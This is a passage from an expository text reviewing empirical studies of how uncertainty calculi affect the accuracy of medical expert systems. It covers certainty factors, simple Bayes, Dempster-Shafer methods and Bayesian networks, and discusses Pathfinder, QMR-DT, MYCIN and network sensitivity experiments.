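Vaughan and colleagues found that builders using the two rule-based methods had set the numbers for conflicting readings too high. They suggested that the builders could not see how their rules interacted, and so could not get both types of case right. The form of the rules may also have misled the builders. Among cases with a high temperature, 69 percent are breakdowns, because the pressure is usually high too. A builder who writes "if the temperature is high, then breakdown" and gives it a strength of about 0.7 has matched that overall rate, but the number is too high for cases where the pressure is normal.

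At least one person built a very accurate system with each calculus, so none of the formulas ruled out high accuracy. The participants ranged from newcomers to experienced builders of expert systems, and all had only just learned the problem. The researchers acknowledged that an experienced builder might get better final results with any of the methods.

Schocken later ran an experiment in which certainty factors did better than likelihood ratios. Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity*, had business students study the records of 66 imaginary companies over six weeks to learn which kinds repaid their loans. The students then supplied numbers for two sets of rules, one with certainty factors and one with likelihood ratios like PROSPECTOR's, and each set ranked eight types of company. For the 28 students whose own rankings were at least somewhat accurate,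 the certainty factors came closer to the true ranking on the whole, although the two methods tied for ten of these students.

The experimenters made the findings satisfy the independence condition that both methods need, so neither method should have had an advantage with perfectly accurate numbers. Schocken and Wang could not explain the difference, but they noted that two findings require two certainty factors or four probabilities, so a student using probabilities has twice as many chances to make a mistake. The experiment tested only rankings, on one problem that suited the formulas, so it shows little about dependent findings.

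If the expert's numbers are poor enough, even a full probabilistic model may lose its advantage. To simulate this, Lehner (1990), in *Robust Inference Policies*, generated 1,000 random joint distributions with one yes/no hypothesis and four findings that could depend on each other in any way, then added random errors to the probabilities. He compared the full model with simple Bayes and with a method that only counts the strong findings for and against the hypothesis. He did not test certainty factors, but they would give the same results as simple Bayes here if they were defined by likelihood ratios and each finding had a second number to use when it was absent.

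| Largest error in the expert's probabilities | Full model | Simple Bayes | Counting strong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.121 | 0.166 |
| 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.224 | 0.219 |
| 0.6 | 0.264 | 0.268 | 0.239 |

The scores are average squared distances from the truth, so lower is better. Even with perfect inputs, the full model scores 0.088 because the findings leave the answer uncertain. Simple Bayes scores 0.033 higher, which means its probabilities were typically off by about 18 percentage points, much more than in the two-finding experiments. The full model's advantage shrinks as the inputs get worse, and counting scores better than the full model when input errors can reach 0.6. At that level of error, none of the methods is of much use, since always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

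## How much diagnostic accuracy was lost in real medical systems?

Nobody knows the joint distribution of diseases and findings in a real hospital. Unlike a simulation, a study of a working program therefore needs a separate gold standard, which is a diagnosis or probability distribution to compare with the program's output. The study also needs to weight errors by how serious they are, because missing a cancer matters much more than confusing two harmless infections.

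The most careful studies of this kind used Pathfinder, a program that helps pathologists diagnose lymph-node diseases from tissue viewed under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began building it in 1983 and changed its method for handling uncertainty more than once.

### Pathfinder's changes of calculus

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, report that the first version of Pathfinder used rules of pure logic, without degrees of belief. The team soon gave it up because it ignored uncertainty and, since it went through its rules in a fixed order, kept asking questions that could not separate the diseases still under consideration. The team distrusted the independence assumptions of simple Bayes, so they based the second version on a special case of Dempster-Shafer theory. Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist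 who supplied most of the knowledge, tried this version on real and imaginary cases and was satisfied with its diagnoses.

The team then realised they could read the numbers Nathwani had already given them as probabilities. They switched the program to simple Bayes without telling him. After running several cases, he exclaimed that its accuracy had improved significantly.

This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the choice of calculus can make a noticeable difference in a large system. It also shows that an expert's approval is weak evidence that a calculus is good, since Nathwani was content with the Dempster-Shafer version until he saw a better one.

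### Measuring harm in micromorts

Heckerman (2013) tested the difference formally in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988. For every pair of diseases in the program, the team asked Nathwani how bad it would be to have one and be diagnosed with the other. He was to answer as if he were the patient, ignoring professional embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit.

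For serious errors, he gave the risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. One such error is mistaking Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, for a viral infection. At the time, prompt treatment cured about 90 percent of patients, but the cure rate would have fallen below 20 percent by the time a misdiagnosed patient returned with major symptoms.

Nathwani rated minor errors by how much he would pay to avoid them, such as $100 for an unnecessary course of antibiotics. His other answers implied that he would pay about $10 to avoid a micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, so the antibiotics counted as 10 micromorts. In a later study he valued a micromort at $20, which would reduce the antibiotics to 5. The conversion works only for small risks, because someone who would accept $1,000 to run a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not agree to die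 for $10 million.

Pathfinder covered 51 diseases at that stage, which makes 2,601 pairs. Nathwani reduced the number to 676 by grouping diseases that have the same treatment and outlook. The work still took him about 20 hours with two people trained in decision analysis.

The gold standard was the probability distribution Nathwani gave after reading the same findings that the program received. A method's loss is the expected harm of its diagnosis minus that of the best available diagnosis, both calculated from his probabilities.

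Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 90 percent chance of mononucleosis, which is harmless, and a 10 percent chance of Hodgkin's disease. Suppose missing Hodgkin's disease does 400,000 micromorts of harm and treating mononucleosis as Hodgkin's disease does 30,000 (both figures are invented). Diagnosing mononucleosis then has an expected harm of 0.1 × 400,000 = 40,000 micromorts, and diagnosing Hodgkin's disease has an expected harm of 0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000. Hodgkin's disease is the better diagnosis even though it is much less likely, and a program that diagnoses mononucleosis instead adds 13,000 micromorts of expected harm.

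Using the patient's true disease as the gold standard has two problems. In this example, a program that gave exactly the right probabilities would look bad whenever the patient had the less likely disease, though a large number of cases would even this out. The more serious problem, described in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991), is that pathologists who don't specialise in lymph nodes overlook or misread some of what is on the slide, so the program works from different observations than those behind the established diagnosis. Having experts enter the findings doesn't help, because they tend to recognise the disease at once and report mostly the features that confirm it, so every version of the program does well.

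The scores therefore measure agreement with one expert rather than with the truth, and they depend on that expert's preferences. Heckerman and colleagues found that Pathfinder's choice of diagnosis could change significantly when they replaced one patient's preferences with another's, so they did not let the working program recommend a diagnosis. It only listed the probabilities and suggested what to look at next.

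### One set of judgments, three calculi

For the 1988 study, Heckerman drew 26 cases at random, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other pathologists had sent to Nathwani for his opinion. A pathology resident examined the slides and recorded the findings. Three methods then calculated a distribution over the diseases from the same judgments of how common each disease is and how often it produces each finding.

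The first method was simple Bayes. The second was odds-likelihood updating for each disease separately, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The third, which Heckerman called the naive Dempster-Shafer method, measured a finding's support for a disease as the probability of the disease given that finding alone. It combined support values X and Y as X + Y - XY and also rescaled the results.

Nathwani rated each distribution from 0 to 10 for how accurately it reflected his beliefs, without knowing which method had produced it. Heckerman weighted all the averages by how common the diseases were.

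| Method | Agreed with the gold-standard diagnosis | Average loss (micromorts) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating had identical losses. Losses with the naive Dempster-Shafer method averaged about 9,800 micromorts more per patient, which is comparable to an additional 1 in 100 chance of death. The difference was statistically significant despite the small number of cases.

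Both methods that depart from probability correspond to certainty factors. Odds-likelihood updating is the parallel rule with certainty factors defined by likelihood ratios. Like MYCIN, it rescales the certainty factors of competing hypotheses, though in a slightly different way. The naive Dempster-Shafer method is the parallel rule for favourable evidence with P(h | e) as the certainty factor. The measured loss from replacing simple Bayes with certainty factors is therefore zero if they are defined by likelihood ratios and 9,800 micromorts if they are P(h | e). The second definition is close to MYCIN's practice, since its experts had mostly given rough estimates of P(h | e).

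An example shows why the two readings differ so much. Suppose diseases A, B and C are equally common, and each of ten findings occurs in 80 percent of A cases, 60 percent of B cases and 20 percent of C cases, independently within each disease. (Heckerman used these percentages in his discussion.) A patient has all ten findings. The last column shows results for the 1975 definition of certainty factors, which the study didn't test, with probabilities rescaled in the same way.

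| Disease | Simple Bayes | Odds-likelihood updating | Naive Dempster-Shafer | 1975 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 57% | 37% | 60% |
| B | 5% | 43% | 36% | 40% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

Each finding alone is evidence against C, lowering its probability from 33 to 12.5 percent. The naive Dempster-Shafer method treats that 12.5 percent as support for C, and the parallel rule combines ten such findings into a belief of 74 percent before rescaling. The method also counts the prior probability again with every finding. Heckerman suspected that ignoring unfavourable evidence did more damage than this overcounting.

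MYCIN had the first of these faults to a lesser degree. The naive Dempster-Shafer method counted every finding in favour of every disease that could produce it. MYCIN had negative certainty factors, and its experts wrote a supporting rule only where they thought a finding supported the conclusion. So 9,800 micromorts probably overstates the loss that MYCIN's use of certainty factors would have caused here. In the example, the 1975 definition gives almost the same result as odds-likelihood updating.

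The table also shows how odds-likelihood updating could match simple Bayes in micromorts and still get lower ratings. It usually picks the same disease but gives it a lower probability. Heckerman found that simple Bayes gave the more concentrated distribution in all but one case. Nathwani usually preferred that distribution, but in five cases he preferred the one from odds-likelihood updating. Heckerman's explanation was that some findings still depended on each other, which made simple Bayes overconfident, and that the flatter distribution partly corrected for this.

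Heckerman and colleagues later wrote that simple Bayes was more accurate than the certainty-factor model. That conclusion is based only on the ratings, where the difference had a significance level of 0.07, weaker than the customary 0.05. The study found no difference in the diagnoses themselves.

Two features of the study probably made simple Bayes look better than it would elsewhere. First, the team had already merged findings that obviously depended on each other. For example, they replaced the size and the distribution of dead tissue with one finding that had a value for each combination of the two. Second, Heckerman dropped two of the 26 cases. Nathwani found the list of findings in these cases confusing, and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of zero, because the expert had called at least one of the observed findings impossible for each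 disease. The naive Dempster-Shafer method never rules a disease out this way, so it would still have ranked the diseases.

### Patients with several diseases

A lymph-node sample almost always contains only one disease, so the probabilities of the diseases in Pathfinder must sum to 1. Rescaling them to that total hides much of the error in a calculus that updates each disease separately. Patients in internal medicine often have several diseases at once, and a program that allows for this can't rescale because the probabilities need not sum to 1.

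Heckerman and Shwe examined this situation using QMR-DT, the probabilistic program with about 600 diseases. They took 20 difficult cases from published hospital conferences and used autopsy findings as the gold standard. Eleven of the patients had more than one disorder. They compared three models: simple Bayes, one equivalent to MYCIN's parallel rule, and a noisy-OR network. All three used probabilities derived from the same source, so only the assumptions differed.

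Overall, the noisy-OR network matched the autopsies best. The parallel rule tended to overestimate the probabilities, and simple Bayes tended to underestimate them. In the first case, a patient with four disorders, the network gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. The parallel rule did so for 43 of the top 50 diseases, which amounts to predicting that the patient had more than 21 of them. Simple Bayes gave no disease a probability above 0.5, because it assumes that a patient has only one disease.

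The parallel rule overestimates because it has no explaining away. In the Quickscore example, two independent diseases each affect 10 percent of patients, and each causes each of two findings with probability 0.8. A patient with both findings has a 54 percent chance of having each disease. The parallel rule treats each disease separately. Each finding occurs in 81.6 percent of patients with a given disease and 8 percent of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 10.2. Two such findings raise the odds of that disease from 1:9 to about 11.6:1, a probability of 92 percent. The rule therefore gives both diseases 92 percent, although either alone would account for both findings. Simple Bayes gives each disease 50 percent, which is close here but would be far too low for a patient who had both.

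This error accumulates across hundreds of diseases that share thousands of findings. Heckerman and Shwe had expected its direction, but its size surprised them. It makes the parallel rule's probabilities nearly useless for deciding which diseases to treat. It may distort the ranking of the diseases less, but the study presents its results as bar charts of the probabilities, with no overall score for each model and no figure for how often the parallel rule ranked the right diseases first.

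Coherence did not guarantee accuracy either. In three cases, each with a single disorder, the noisy-OR network ranked the correct diagnosis 74th, 116th and 212th. In two other single-disorder cases, simple Bayes came closer to the autopsy result than the network did. Heckerman and Shwe pointed out that an autopsy shows what the patient had, which may not be what the findings made most likely. Even so, a rank of 212th suggests that the knowledge base had errors or gaps.

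The parallel rule produced its worst probabilities in the comparison where it saved the most computing time. It took less than a second per case, while sampling from the network took up to three hours.

### The price of assuming independence

The 1988 study compared methods that all assumed some form of independence. Heckerman and Nathwani asked how much a program loses by assuming independence when it stays within probability theory. Pathfinder 1 used simple Bayes, while Pathfinder 2 used a Bayesian network that represented dependencies between findings. For example, in certain diseases, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make damage to the channels between them much more likely. Both programs assumed one disease per patient and by then covered more than 60 diseases.

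A pathologist who was not the project's expert recorded the findings in 53 cases. The gold standard was again Nathwani's distribution based on the list of findings.

| | Pathfinder 1 (simple Bayes) | Pathfinder 2 (network) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the program | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent on the structure | none | 35 |
| Hours spent on the probabilities | 40 | 39 |
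| Agreed with the gold-standard diagnosis | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |
| Average rating (0 to 10) | 7.99 | 8.94 |

The network contained more than four times as many probabilities as simple Bayes, but Nathwani supplied fewer because the software could calculate the rest from his. Pathfinder 2 took about 85 hours to build, compared with about 48 for Pathfinder 1, because of the extra work on its structure. Both totals include eight hours spent defining the diseases and findings. Working out the harm of each misdiagnosis took about 60 more hours, but both versions used the same figures.

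At Nathwani's price of $20 per micromort, the network was worth about $6,500 more per patient, which Heckerman and Nathwani rounded to $6,000. They valued their combined time at $400 an hour, so the additional 40 hours cost $16,000, which the network would recover after three patients. The calculation assumes that pathologists always accept the program's diagnosis and that the difference of 324 micromorts is real.

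The evidence for that difference is thin. Pathfinder 1's total loss of about 18,000 micromorts came from the only six cases in which it disagreed with the gold standard. The published standard deviation, 1,684 micromorts, implies that a single case accounted for nearly half of that loss or more. Without that case, the difference would be much smaller. A statistical test gave a significance level of 0.08 for the losses, compared with 0.007 for Nathwani's ratings.

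Representing dependencies accounted for only part of the gain. Heckerman and Nathwani examined the 12 cases in which the network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points, and found more than one cause in some of them. In three cases, the pathologist had observed findings that depended on each other, which simple Bayes wrongly treats as independent. In five others, the network helped because its questions were easier for Nathwani to answer. For example, when he estimated the colour of the large cells in a disease, he no longer had to average over the different cell types in his head, because the program asked about each type separately.

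Other improvements had little to do with independence. Better software for entering probabilities helped in four cases, and in two Nathwani knew more than before. For Pathfinder 1, he had said that clusters of a certain cell never occur in most diseases. He then saw them in unexpected places while evaluating that program, and spent the next year looking out for them.

The network did worse by more than 1.5 points in three cases. One of these resulted from a maintenance mistake, because the team had missed some entries in the network's tables. When a builder changes the probability of a finding from zero, other tables may need new entries for a situation that used to be impossible.

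Pathfinder 2's loss of 16 micromorts shows only that the network closely reproduced its expert's judgment, because his opinion was the gold standard. Heckerman and Nathwani went further and considered the loss strong evidence that the network was at least as accurate as the expert. They also report a separate study that used the true disease as the gold standard. In that study, mistakes in reading the slides completely obscured the difference between the two versions, so for an ordinary pathologist, seeing the right features mattered more than how the program combined them.

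The two Pathfinder studies together suggest that independence assumptions did more harm than incoherence. Odds-likelihood updating, which was incoherent before rescaling, lost no more than simple Bayes. Replacing simple Bayes with a network that represented dependencies appears to have reduced the loss by hundreds of micromorts. But one study's figures can't be subtracted from the other's, because the studies used different cases, weighting and micromort prices.

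### Rules and a network at two hospitals

Onísko and colleagues compared the Dutch program for liver disease with the Bayesian network from Warsaw, using the records of 699 patients in Warsaw and 181 in Rotterdam. Unlike the experiments above, this one tested a complete rule-based program with certainty factors that an expert had chosen directly.

The two programs had only two diseases in common, and only primary biliary cirrhosis (PBC), a chronic disease that destroys small bile ducts in the liver, was frequent enough in both sets of records for a comparison. The test was therefore whether each program could tell patients with PBC from patients with other liver diseases. The rule-based program often reached no conclusion, but a network always has a most probable disease. To make the comparison fair, the researchers counted a patient as unclassified by the network unless some diagnosis reached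 a probability of 50 percent.

The researchers trained the network separately on each hospital's records. When they tested it on patients from the same hospital, they left each patient's own record out of the training.

| Patients | Program | With PBC: correct | With PBC: missed | With PBC: unclassified | Without PBC: correct | Without PBC: false alarm | Without PBC: unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
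| Warsaw | Rules | 174 | 11 | 95 | 85 | 15 | 319 |
| Warsaw | Network trained in Warsaw | 263 | 13 | 4 | 190 | 61 | 168 |
| Warsaw | Network trained in Rotterdam | 170 | 9 | 101 | 76 | 12 | 331 |
| Rotterdam | Rules | 11 | 2 | 2 | 143 | 1 | 22 |
| Rotterdam | Network trained in Rotterdam | 12 | 3 | 0 | 65 | 1 | 100 |
| Rotterdam | Network trained in Warsaw | 14 | 1 | 0 | 71 | 57 | 38 |

In Warsaw, the network trained there diagnosed 65 percent of all patients correctly and the rules 37 percent. In Rotterdam, the rules diagnosed 85 percent correctly and the network trained there 43 percent. Each program was more accurate than the other in its own country. Onísko and colleagues explain that each program could use all the available data on its original records, but for the other hospital's patients could use only the 46 findings that both programs shared.

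Their summary makes the network look better than the full table does. They report that the rules left around 35 percent of the Warsaw patients unclassified and the network only 2 percent. These figures roughly match the results for patients with PBC, but among all 699 patients, the rules left 59 percent unclassified and the network 25 percent. They also say that the network always found a higher share of the PBC cases, but when trained on data from Rotterdam, it found 170 in Warsaw, while the rules found 174.

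The version of the network trained on Rotterdam records gives the best indication of how much the choice between certainty factors and probability mattered, because neither it nor the rules had learned from Warsaw patients. Their results in Warsaw were almost the same. The rules diagnosed 259 patients correctly and 26 incorrectly, while the network diagnosed 246 correctly and 21 incorrectly. When the network learned from Warsaw records, it diagnosed 453 correctly. On these figures, the network's large advantage in Warsaw came from local data, and the choice of method made little difference. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the network, because the Rotterdam records included only 15 patients with PBC.

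A program that learns from data can also become less accurate when it is used somewhere new. In Rotterdam, the network trained in Warsaw wrongly diagnosed PBC in 57 of the 166 patients who didn't have it, while the rules made that mistake once. A likely reason is that 40 percent of the Warsaw patients had PBC, but only 8 percent of those in Rotterdam did. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 makes PBC 57 percent likely in Warsaw, which is over the threshold, but only 15 percent likely in Rotterdam. A builder could correct much of this by lowering the network's prior probability of PBC.

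A cleaner experiment would keep the knowledge the same and change only the calculus, as the Pathfinder studies tried to do. This is difficult when the knowledge starts out as rules. *Converting a rule-based expert system into a belief network* (1993) reports an attempt with the same Dutch program. The rules helped in choosing the variables, but they did not contain much of the medical knowledge that a network needs, and collecting it took significant further work.

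### Abdominal pain

Acute abdominal pain, on which the Leeds program had done so well, became the usual problem for comparing diagnostic methods. In *The Formal Design and Evaluation of a Variety of Medical Diagnostic Programs*, Todd and Stamper collected 1,270 past cases in which doctors had suspected a gynaecological cause, and tested whether accounting for dependencies between findings makes a program more accurate. They tried statistical methods and methods based on expert knowledge, but neither improved significantly on simple Bayes, whose accuracy was close to the best possible on these patients.

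In 1995, *Evaluating Four Diagnostic Methods with Acute Abdominal Pain Cases* compared four expert systems on 1,254 patients. They included one that used Bayes' theorem, one that matched patients to similar past cases, and one that relied on experts' diagnostic knowledge. The differences in overall performance were small and not statistically significant, and the quality of the knowledge base and patient data mattered more than the method of inference.

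These results agree with an earlier comparison for dyspepsia, or indigestion. *Alternatives to Bayes?* (1980) tested a rule-based program modelled on clinical thinking against a successful Bayesian one and concluded that rules might be an efficient alternative. However, none of the three studies isolates the effect of certainty factors, and a program can use rules without them.

Comparisons of commercial products provide even less evidence about the calculus, because each product has its own knowledge base. In *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994), the programs suggested on average fewer than half of the diagnoses that experts had listed as reasonable, plus about two per case that the experts had not thought of but found relevant. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (2022) compared online diagnostic aids with one another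 and with physicians.

In the 1995 study, the systems that learned only from past cases had slightly higher overall accuracy because they tended to diagnose common diseases. The systems that used expert knowledge were more sensitive to uncommon, serious diseases, so weighting each error by its harm, as the Pathfinder studies did, could have reversed the order.

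## Why do incoherent systems often diagnose well anyway?

MYCIN's formulas contradict probability theory even in simple cases, yet in its best-known test the program chose treatments about as well as infectious disease specialists. Several explanations are possible, but only some would apply to other diagnostic programs.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five infectious-disease faculty members, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student) received the same written summaries and had to choose drugs before anyone had identified the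 organism. The treatment the hospital's doctors had actually given counted as a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. They marked each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

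| Prescriber | Favourable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most specialists approved (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members (average) | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

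MYCIN received the most favourable ratings, 52, but the best faculty member received 50. Yu and colleagues found a significant difference among the ten prescribers, but did not report one between MYCIN and the faculty. The hospital's doctors also covered every treatable organism, but often by prescribing more drugs than the patient needed.

In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, and at least half the specialists preferred a combination of drugs. These were disagreements about how to treat a particular organism, so the certainty factors probably didn't cause them.

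The specialists' ratings were too inconsistent to reveal small errors. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's retrospective, pairs of specialists agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59 percent of the time on average. Since 428 of the 800 ratings were favourable, random ratings would have agreed about half the time. Ratings this inconsistent can be used to tell a specialist from a student, but not to determine whether MYCIN would have done slightly better with a coherent calculus.

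The team had already noticed this problem. In two earlier studies of blood infections, MYCIN's approval rate was about 75 percent among experts who knew they were judging a program. The team had hoped for 90 percent, and only the meningitis study showed that human specialists would also have fallen short of that.

Yu and colleagues said MYCIN succeeded because its knowledge was detailed and up to date, and because it never overlooked a rare disease or failed to ask an important question. Its knowledge also overlapped. In one case, purple spots on the skin pointed to meningococcal meningitis, but the patient's age and spinal fluid would have led MYCIN to treat for it even without the spots. None of these reasons concerns the formulas for combining evidence.

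### Coarser numbers, same treatment

In 1979 William Clancey and Gregory Cooper tested how much the certainty factors themselves mattered. They reran the ten meningitis cases after rounding the certainty factor of every rule to a coarser scale. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results:

| Values allowed from 0 to 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms (of 10) | Cases with a different treatment (of 10) |
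|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps of 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Steps of 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| Steps of 0.333 | 5 | 1 |
| Only 0, 0.5 and 1 | 9 | 3 |

The finer scales are a milder test than they seem because, apart from 1, the values the experts used most often were 0.8 and 0.2. Steps of 0.1 or 0.2 leave these values unchanged, and steps of 0.25 move them by only 0.05. The coarsest scale is a much harsher test because it rounds 0.8 up to certainty and 0.2 down to no evidence. This changed the list of organisms in nine cases, but seven patients would still have received the same treatment.

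Part of the reason is that one drug often works against many organisms. Suppose the correct list contains organisms A and B, but the program lists A and C. If the same drug kills all three, the error makes no difference to the patient.

Treatment decisions also depend on thresholds. If leaving an infection untreated does 19 times as much harm as giving an unnecessary antibiotic, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of infection is above 5 percent. A program that gives 60 percent when the correct figure is 20 percent still leads to the right decision, because both figures are above 5 percent.

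The structure of MYCIN's rules also helped. Its chains of rules were short, and the conditions of a rule were often certain, so multiplying certainty factors along a chain changed little. Often only one rule applied to a conclusion, so the parallel combination rule had nothing to combine except on a few key questions.

The MYCIN team concluded that the content and structure of the rules mattered more than the exact certainty factors. But Clancey and Cooper changed only these factors and kept the formulas, so their test doesn't show that a different calculus would have led to the same treatments. The result also applies only to problems where a treatment can cover several possibilities at once.

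### Engineers who work around the formulas

Schocken's theorem implied that the certainty-factor formulas suited few real problems, so he had to explain why systems using them had performed impressively. He suggested that experienced builders understood the theorem's result intuitively and were already adding intermediate hypotheses, the remedy he recommended. He also suggested that the 1975 definition might be the wrong interpretation of certainty factors, and Heckerman's work supports this second explanation.

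Schocken gave no data on what builders did, but the MYCIN team's records contain some evidence. Shortliffe's thesis told rule-writers to put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. In a 1976 memo, Clancey admitted that he had not appreciated the point until he tried an example with three rules about whether to carry an umbrella:

- if the forecast gives a 20 percent chance of rain, then rain (0.1)
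- if it is summer, then rain (-0.9)
- if there are many clouds, then rain (0.1)

When all three conditions hold, MYCIN's original formulas give -0.71, strong evidence against rain, and Van Melle's later formula gives -0.88. Clancey judged the evidence to be 0.5 in favour, because clouds and a forecast of possible rain are much stronger evidence of rain in a season when both are unusual. His remedy was a separate rule for the combination, so that the expert judges the combined evidence directly instead of relying on the parallel rule.

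This is consistent with MYCIN, where one rule often determined a conclusion. If a rule has four conditions, its certainty factor may already reflect the dependence among them, because the expert chose it with all four in mind.

The builders also fitted their numbers to the formulas. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, used many small certainty factors, such as 0.05 and 0.15, which had no effect until their combined value exceeded MYCIN's 0.2 cutoff. He adjusted them until he found a scale that worked with the cutoff and the parallel rule. After that, when the program gave a wrong answer, he looked for missing medical information instead of changing the scale.

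Yu's colleagues worried about the result. Bruce Buchanan didn't want the rules to depend on a formula that the team hoped to replace. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. Yu replied that his scale at least gave such a doctor clear guidelines, which the older rules for blood infections lacked.

Testing exposed other mistakes. By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases through the program and revised the rules whenever they found a problem. Such revision can correct for a lot of dependence between findings, but only in combinations that the builders think of or meet in a test case. Simulations also showed that even the best tuning leaves errors when findings interact strongly. Nobody measured how much dependence remained in MYCIN's rules, so Schocken's explanation is plausible but unproven.

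### Counting a finding twice

A program can also pick the right diagnosis without correcting for dependence. In *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, Domingos and Pazzani (1997) asked when simple Bayes makes the best choice even though its independence assumption is false. Zero-one loss counts a wrong answer as 1 and a right answer as 0, no matter how confident the program was.

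Their example has three findings, A, B and C, but B is a copy of A, so simple Bayes counts A twice. Suppose that half of all patients have a disease, that A alone raises its probability to 70 percent, and that A and C are independent both among patients with the disease and among those without it. The table shows the probability of disease for a patient with all three findings.

| Probability of disease given C alone | Correct probability given all findings | Simple Bayes |
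|---|---|---|
| 40% | 61% | 78% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |

Simple Bayes overestimates the probability by 17 to 21 percentage points in every row, but it picks the wrong answer only in the middle one. With this A, it picks the wrong answer only if C alone gives a probability between about 16 and 30 percent. If the probabilities given A alone and C alone were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, counting A twice would give the wrong answer in about 10 percent of cases. With more copies of A, this would rise towards 25 percent.

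Domingos and Pazzani also compared simple Bayes with three more sophisticated learning methods on 28 real data sets, several of them medical. Simple Bayes had the highest average accuracy, 79.1 percent, and beat C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees, on 19 of the 28. For example, it was more accurate than C4.5 at diagnosing heart disease (81.9 versus 77.5 percent) but less accurate at diagnosing an underactive thyroid (97.5 versus 99.1 percent).

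Many of the data sets contained strongly dependent findings. The average amount of dependence accounted for at most 4 percent of the variation in simple Bayes's lead over each rival, so it was almost useless for predicting where simple Bayes would do well. But all the methods learned from a limited number of examples, and a simple method can win then because it has fewer numbers to estimate. The experiment therefore does not show how simple Bayes compares with a correct model of the dependencies.

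For a yes/no question, the parallel rule matches simple Bayes if likelihood ratios define the certainty factors, so the argument about choices applies to it too. The argument doesn't cover MYCIN's rules for chains or for "and" and "or".

The argument also assumes that only the choice of diagnosis matters. Domingos and Pazzani give the example of a program that puts a probability at 99 percent when it is really 51 percent. The most probable answer is the same, but a surgeon who needs to be 90 percent sure before operating would wrongly go ahead. They acknowledge that in medicine, missing a disease and diagnosing one that isn't there generally do different amounts of harm.

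### Wrong numbers and wrong structure

Coherent systems can also tolerate bad numbers. Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues experimented on Bayesian networks for liver and bile disease in *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996). Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues describe the experiment and try to explain its results in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* (2013), first presented in 1996.

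The researchers took three parts of a large network, with two, three and four diseases and up to 245 variables. They generated test patients from the full network, so they knew which diseases each patient had. Then they added random errors to the probabilities. At the lowest level of noise, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by 10, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. At the highest level, the typical factor was 1,000.

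Even large errors only modestly reduced the average probability assigned to the true diagnosis. Errors in the probability that a disease causes a finding did more harm than errors in the prior probabilities or in the leak probabilities, which cover causes outside the network. Reducing four grades of severity to "present" and "absent" had no significant effect.

One explanation is that the correct probabilities were often close to 0 or 1. When the program had all the findings, the average probability of the true diagnosis was 0.978 before any noise, so most errors were too small to matter. With less evidence, the probabilities are closer to the middle, where errors can change them more.

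The other explanation is that an average can hide errors. Henrion and colleagues imagine patients who have a 70 percent chance of a disease. Program A always gives 70 percent. Program B randomly gives 100 percent half the time and 40 percent the other half. Both give the true diagnosis an average probability of 0.58 (the paper prints 0.56), so they get the same score.

Program B is worse. Its average squared error is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for program A. With program A, a doctor who treats anyone with a probability above 50 percent would treat all these patients, but with program B, only half of them. Henrion and colleagues acknowledged that their measure can reward inaccurate probabilities, but argued that noise that doesn't harm the diagnosis shouldn't harm the decision. Their example contradicts this if "diagnosis" means the average probability they measured.

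In *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, Kipersztok and Wang (2001) also criticised the use of averages. They tested three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems. Their preliminary results showed that some networks were more sensitive to imprecise numbers than researchers had believed. They recommended checking whether noise changes the order of the most probable causes.

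Henrion and colleagues concluded that builders should worry more about including the right diseases, findings and relationships than about precise probabilities. One reason is that random errors in many numbers partly cancel, while a mistake about dependence can bias every step in the same direction.

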